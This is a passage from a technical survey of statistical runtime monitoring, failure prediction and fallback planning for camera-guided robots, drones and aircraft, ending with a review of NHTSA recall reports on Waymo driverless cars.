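Here $C_S(\pi)$ is the average cost in the training environments, and $D_2$ measures how far training moved the distribution over policies. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and its formula does not include the number of pixels.

The robot then attempts its task in $n$ new environments, with an average cost of $C'$. The test flags them as OOD if

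$$C' - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} > \bar C ,$$

where the square root allows for bad luck in the new trials. The chance of a false alarm is at most $\delta+\delta'$. A similar test, based on a lower limit for the training cost, can confirm that the new environments are no worse than the old ones. If neither test is conclusive, the answer is "unknown", which is how the method can bound both kinds of error.

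Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10%, with $\delta=1\%$ and $\delta'=4\%$. The test flags the environments only if the robot fails at least six times in ten trials, or at least 23 times in 100. Confirming that conditions are no worse would take at least 161 trials in a row without a failure. A few trials can therefore reveal a drastic change, but they cannot show that a good robot is still performing well.

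The researchers trained a robot arm to pick up 500 simulated mugs using depth images from an overhead camera. They report a 10% limit on its failure rate. The formula above gives at least 14% for 500 mugs, so they probably used a tighter version. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the test detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. It also detected when they placed mugs over too wide an area, at a range of 0.4 metres in simulation and 0.5 metres with the real arm.

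A drone's policy chose manoeuvres from depth images of 50 by 50 pixels. In the main simulations, the cost rose from 0 at half a metre from an obstacle to 1 at contact, so near misses counted too. One set of environments had a new arrangement of obstacles but was about as easy as the training environments. Maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of test batches from this set, maximum logit flagged 98.6%, and the cost-based test flagged 0.1%. On slightly harder environments, however, the first two scores also flagged more batches than the cost-based test did.

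With a real drone, the test detected a fan's wind of about 5 metres per second, although wind is invisible in a depth image. The test did not reach its 95% threshold after ten flights between more closely spaced obstacles. The researchers computed the drone's depth images from obstacle positions measured by motion capture, so the flights don't show how the policy would perform on camera images of unfamiliar objects.

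The test's main drawback is that it can respond only after the robot has performed badly. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using predicted costs instead. The test also judges a batch of environments, so a car cannot use it to flag a single crate.

### Predicting failure from camera images

A follow-up, *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022), trains a network to predict failure from the robot's recent sensor readings. PAC-Bayes theory again bounds both false alarms and missed failures. In experiments with a drone and a robot arm, the bounds closely matched the measured error rates.

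Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use conformal prediction to put a margin of error around a predicted chance of safety, such as the chance that a car will still be on the track 100 frames later. One version of their method works as follows:

1. A network compresses each image of 4,096 pixels into 32 numbers.
2. A second network forecasts those numbers for future frames.
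3. A third network estimates the chance that the forecast situation is safe.
4. Calibration sorts held-out predictions into bins and repeatedly draws random samples from each bin. For each sample, it records the difference between the average predicted chance and the share of cases that were actually safe. A high quantile of these differences becomes the bin's margin.

With a margin of 9 percentage points, a predicted chance of 80% becomes a range from 71% to 89%.

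The researchers tested the margins on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car. The target was 95%, and the margins covered the actual error 96.2%, 96.1% and 98.5% of the time, respectively. The margins averaged 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points.

The guarantee applies to the average over a bin, not to a particular moment. If 80% of the cases in a bin are straight sections with a 100% chance of safety and 20% are bends with a 50% chance, the average chance is 90%. A prediction of 90% for every case would need hardly any margin, although it is 40 percentage points too high on the bends. Mao and colleagues also note that the guarantee is relative to the held-out data in the bins, so the evidence that it holds on new trips comes from their tests.

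Yes-or-no predictions were much less reliable. For the racing car, the eight predictors tested labelled 17% to 29% of unsafe situations as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 34% to 54% at 180 frames.

The network that judges safety labelled 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe on ordinary racing images, but 52.8% on distorted images produced by the forecasting network. Adjusting the network to each image, without labels, reduced this to 7.1%. The distorted images showed familiar scenes, so this result doesn't show how the method would handle a new kind of object. The researchers expect unfamiliar trips to produce wider margins, but calibration fixes each bin's margin in advance, so a confident wrong prediction gets the same margin as a confident right one.

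*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that many unfamiliar images are harmless, so its method raises an alarm only if the images are unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also unusually uncertain. The method calibrates both thresholds on successful runs, which limits false alarms but does not bound missed failures.

### Switching to a fallback

A warning is useful only if a person or a system can act on it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a proof of concept that warns test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. Robots usually need an automatic response. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a backup controller takes over when the predicted chance that a robot's planned actions will spill a bottle exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction.

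*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) extends the guarantee from the monitor to the vehicle's behaviour. In its simulation, an aircraft taxis along a runway while a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. In a trial of 20 runs, the estimates deteriorated as soon as rain began, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

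Their monitor uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder as its OOD score and brakes when the score is too high. To calibrate it, they took these steps:

1. They defined a fault as an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees.
2. They ran the aircraft 100 times in varied weather, with its true position known.
3. For each run with a fault, they recorded the OOD score at the first moment of the fault.
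4. They set the threshold low enough that nearly all of these scores would trigger the brakes.

Each run contributes at most one score, so the correlation between successive frames doesn't matter. If $N$ calibration runs contain a fault, the probability of missing a new fault is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + d_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen tolerance and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the calibration faults and the new ones. With 49 faults and a tolerance of 8%, the bound is 10% if the new faults come from the same distribution. This bounds misses, which tests calibrated only on familiar images cannot do, but it requires examples of the network failing.

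In 900 further runs, the share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every tolerance tested. The monitor raised almost no false alarms, even at a tolerance of 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which the monitor braked would otherwise have ended in failure.

Braking works for the aircraft because it requires only the speed, which other sensors measure, and because a stopped aircraft stays where it is. A drone that loses its vision above a busy road has no such easy option. The planner therefore makes two plans at every step, one that continues the mission and one that reaches a safe state without the camera. Both plans begin with the same action, so the drone can still switch to the second plan after taking it.

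In simulation, the drone slowed before a road and crossed only once a safe landing place on the far side was guaranteed to be within reach. With a planner that looked for a landing place only after vision had failed, the drone landed on the road. These simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not the detection.

*CoCoNav* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots moving through crowds. It checks a normal plan and a contingency plan against error bounds that it updates as the robot moves, and brakes if neither plan passes. According to the paper, such guarantees depend on the model of the robot's motion, the model of uncertainty and whether a fallback is available. On a motorway, for example, stopping suddenly to avoid a crate might cause a collision from behind.

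### What an outcome guarantee assumes

A bound on the outcome doesn't depend on the dimension of the image, but it still assumes that new trips resemble the calibration trips. In the aircraft example, the term $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how far this assumption fails, and Sinha and colleagues state that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. Objects absent from the calibration trips can therefore raise the miss rate above the intended limit, as they can with conformal guarantees for images.

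The robot's own behaviour can also break the assumption. A drone that flies cautiously during calibration and fast afterwards will encounter different situations. The aircraft study therefore collected its calibration runs with the same controller that it later tested, and replaced the monitor in those runs with a supervisor that had access to the true error.

Rare failures are also hard to bound. A developer needs about three million trips without a collision to show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one collision per million trips. When applied to crashes, the PAC-Bayes formula adds at least 3.3 percentage points to the measured crash rate even with 10,000 training environments and $\delta=1\%$, which is far too much. Simulators can supply more trips and faults, but only of kinds that someone has thought to simulate.

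Dean and Recht's guarantee for a camera-controlled vehicle requires a small perception error everywhere in a densely sampled, unchanging scene. A fallback relaxes this requirement by allowing an error of any size once the monitor has raised the alarm. But if the monitor misses the fault, for example by giving a crate the same score as asphalt, the car won't brake, and the guarantee then depends on how often such crates appeared in calibration. Additional sensors may help, since a lidar can detect an object blocking the lane without identifying it.

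### Recalls of driverless cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the recall reports that manufacturers must submit, which provide some evidence from public roads. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has filed several. None of the five discussed below establishes that unfamiliar input was the cause.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles. According to Fox 26 Houston's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*, Waymo said after two minor collisions that its software might wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. The software could make this error even if it recognised the vehicle correctly. The towed vehicle's movement may have been unfamiliar to the software, but Waymo's explanation does not establish this.

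Waymo's 2025 recall concerned collisions with chains and gates. It covered 1,212 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 26 December 2024 (NHTSA, 2025). NHTSA had opened an inquiry in May 2024, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* reports that the agency cited 16 collisions with stationary or semi-stationary objects. Fox 26 Houston reports that NHTSA described some of the objects as ones that "a competent driver would be expected to avoid". An object that is obvious to a person can still be rare in a network's training data, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* lists the cause only as "NR", the same entry it has for other unanswered questions.

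Two 2026 recalls involve unusual road conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an unoccupied vehicle that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April. A letter from NHTSA (2026) concerns 3,871 vehicles whose software might let them enter closed freeway construction zones. Floods and closed lanes are plausible examples of unfamiliar input, but the cause section is blank in both the flood report and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the construction zones.

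The most detailed explanation concerns poles. Waymo recalled more than 670 cars after one of them hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix in May 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* lists three conditions that had to occur together for a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
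- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.

The low score suggests that the software had detected an object but underestimated the harm of hitting it. An OOD detector might not have helped, because the description doesn't indicate that the pole looked unfamiliar. This recall supports a guarantee for the whole system, since a bound on pixel labels would not have covered the map or the damage score. A bound on collisions would have covered both, but only if the calibration trips had included poles in similar places.
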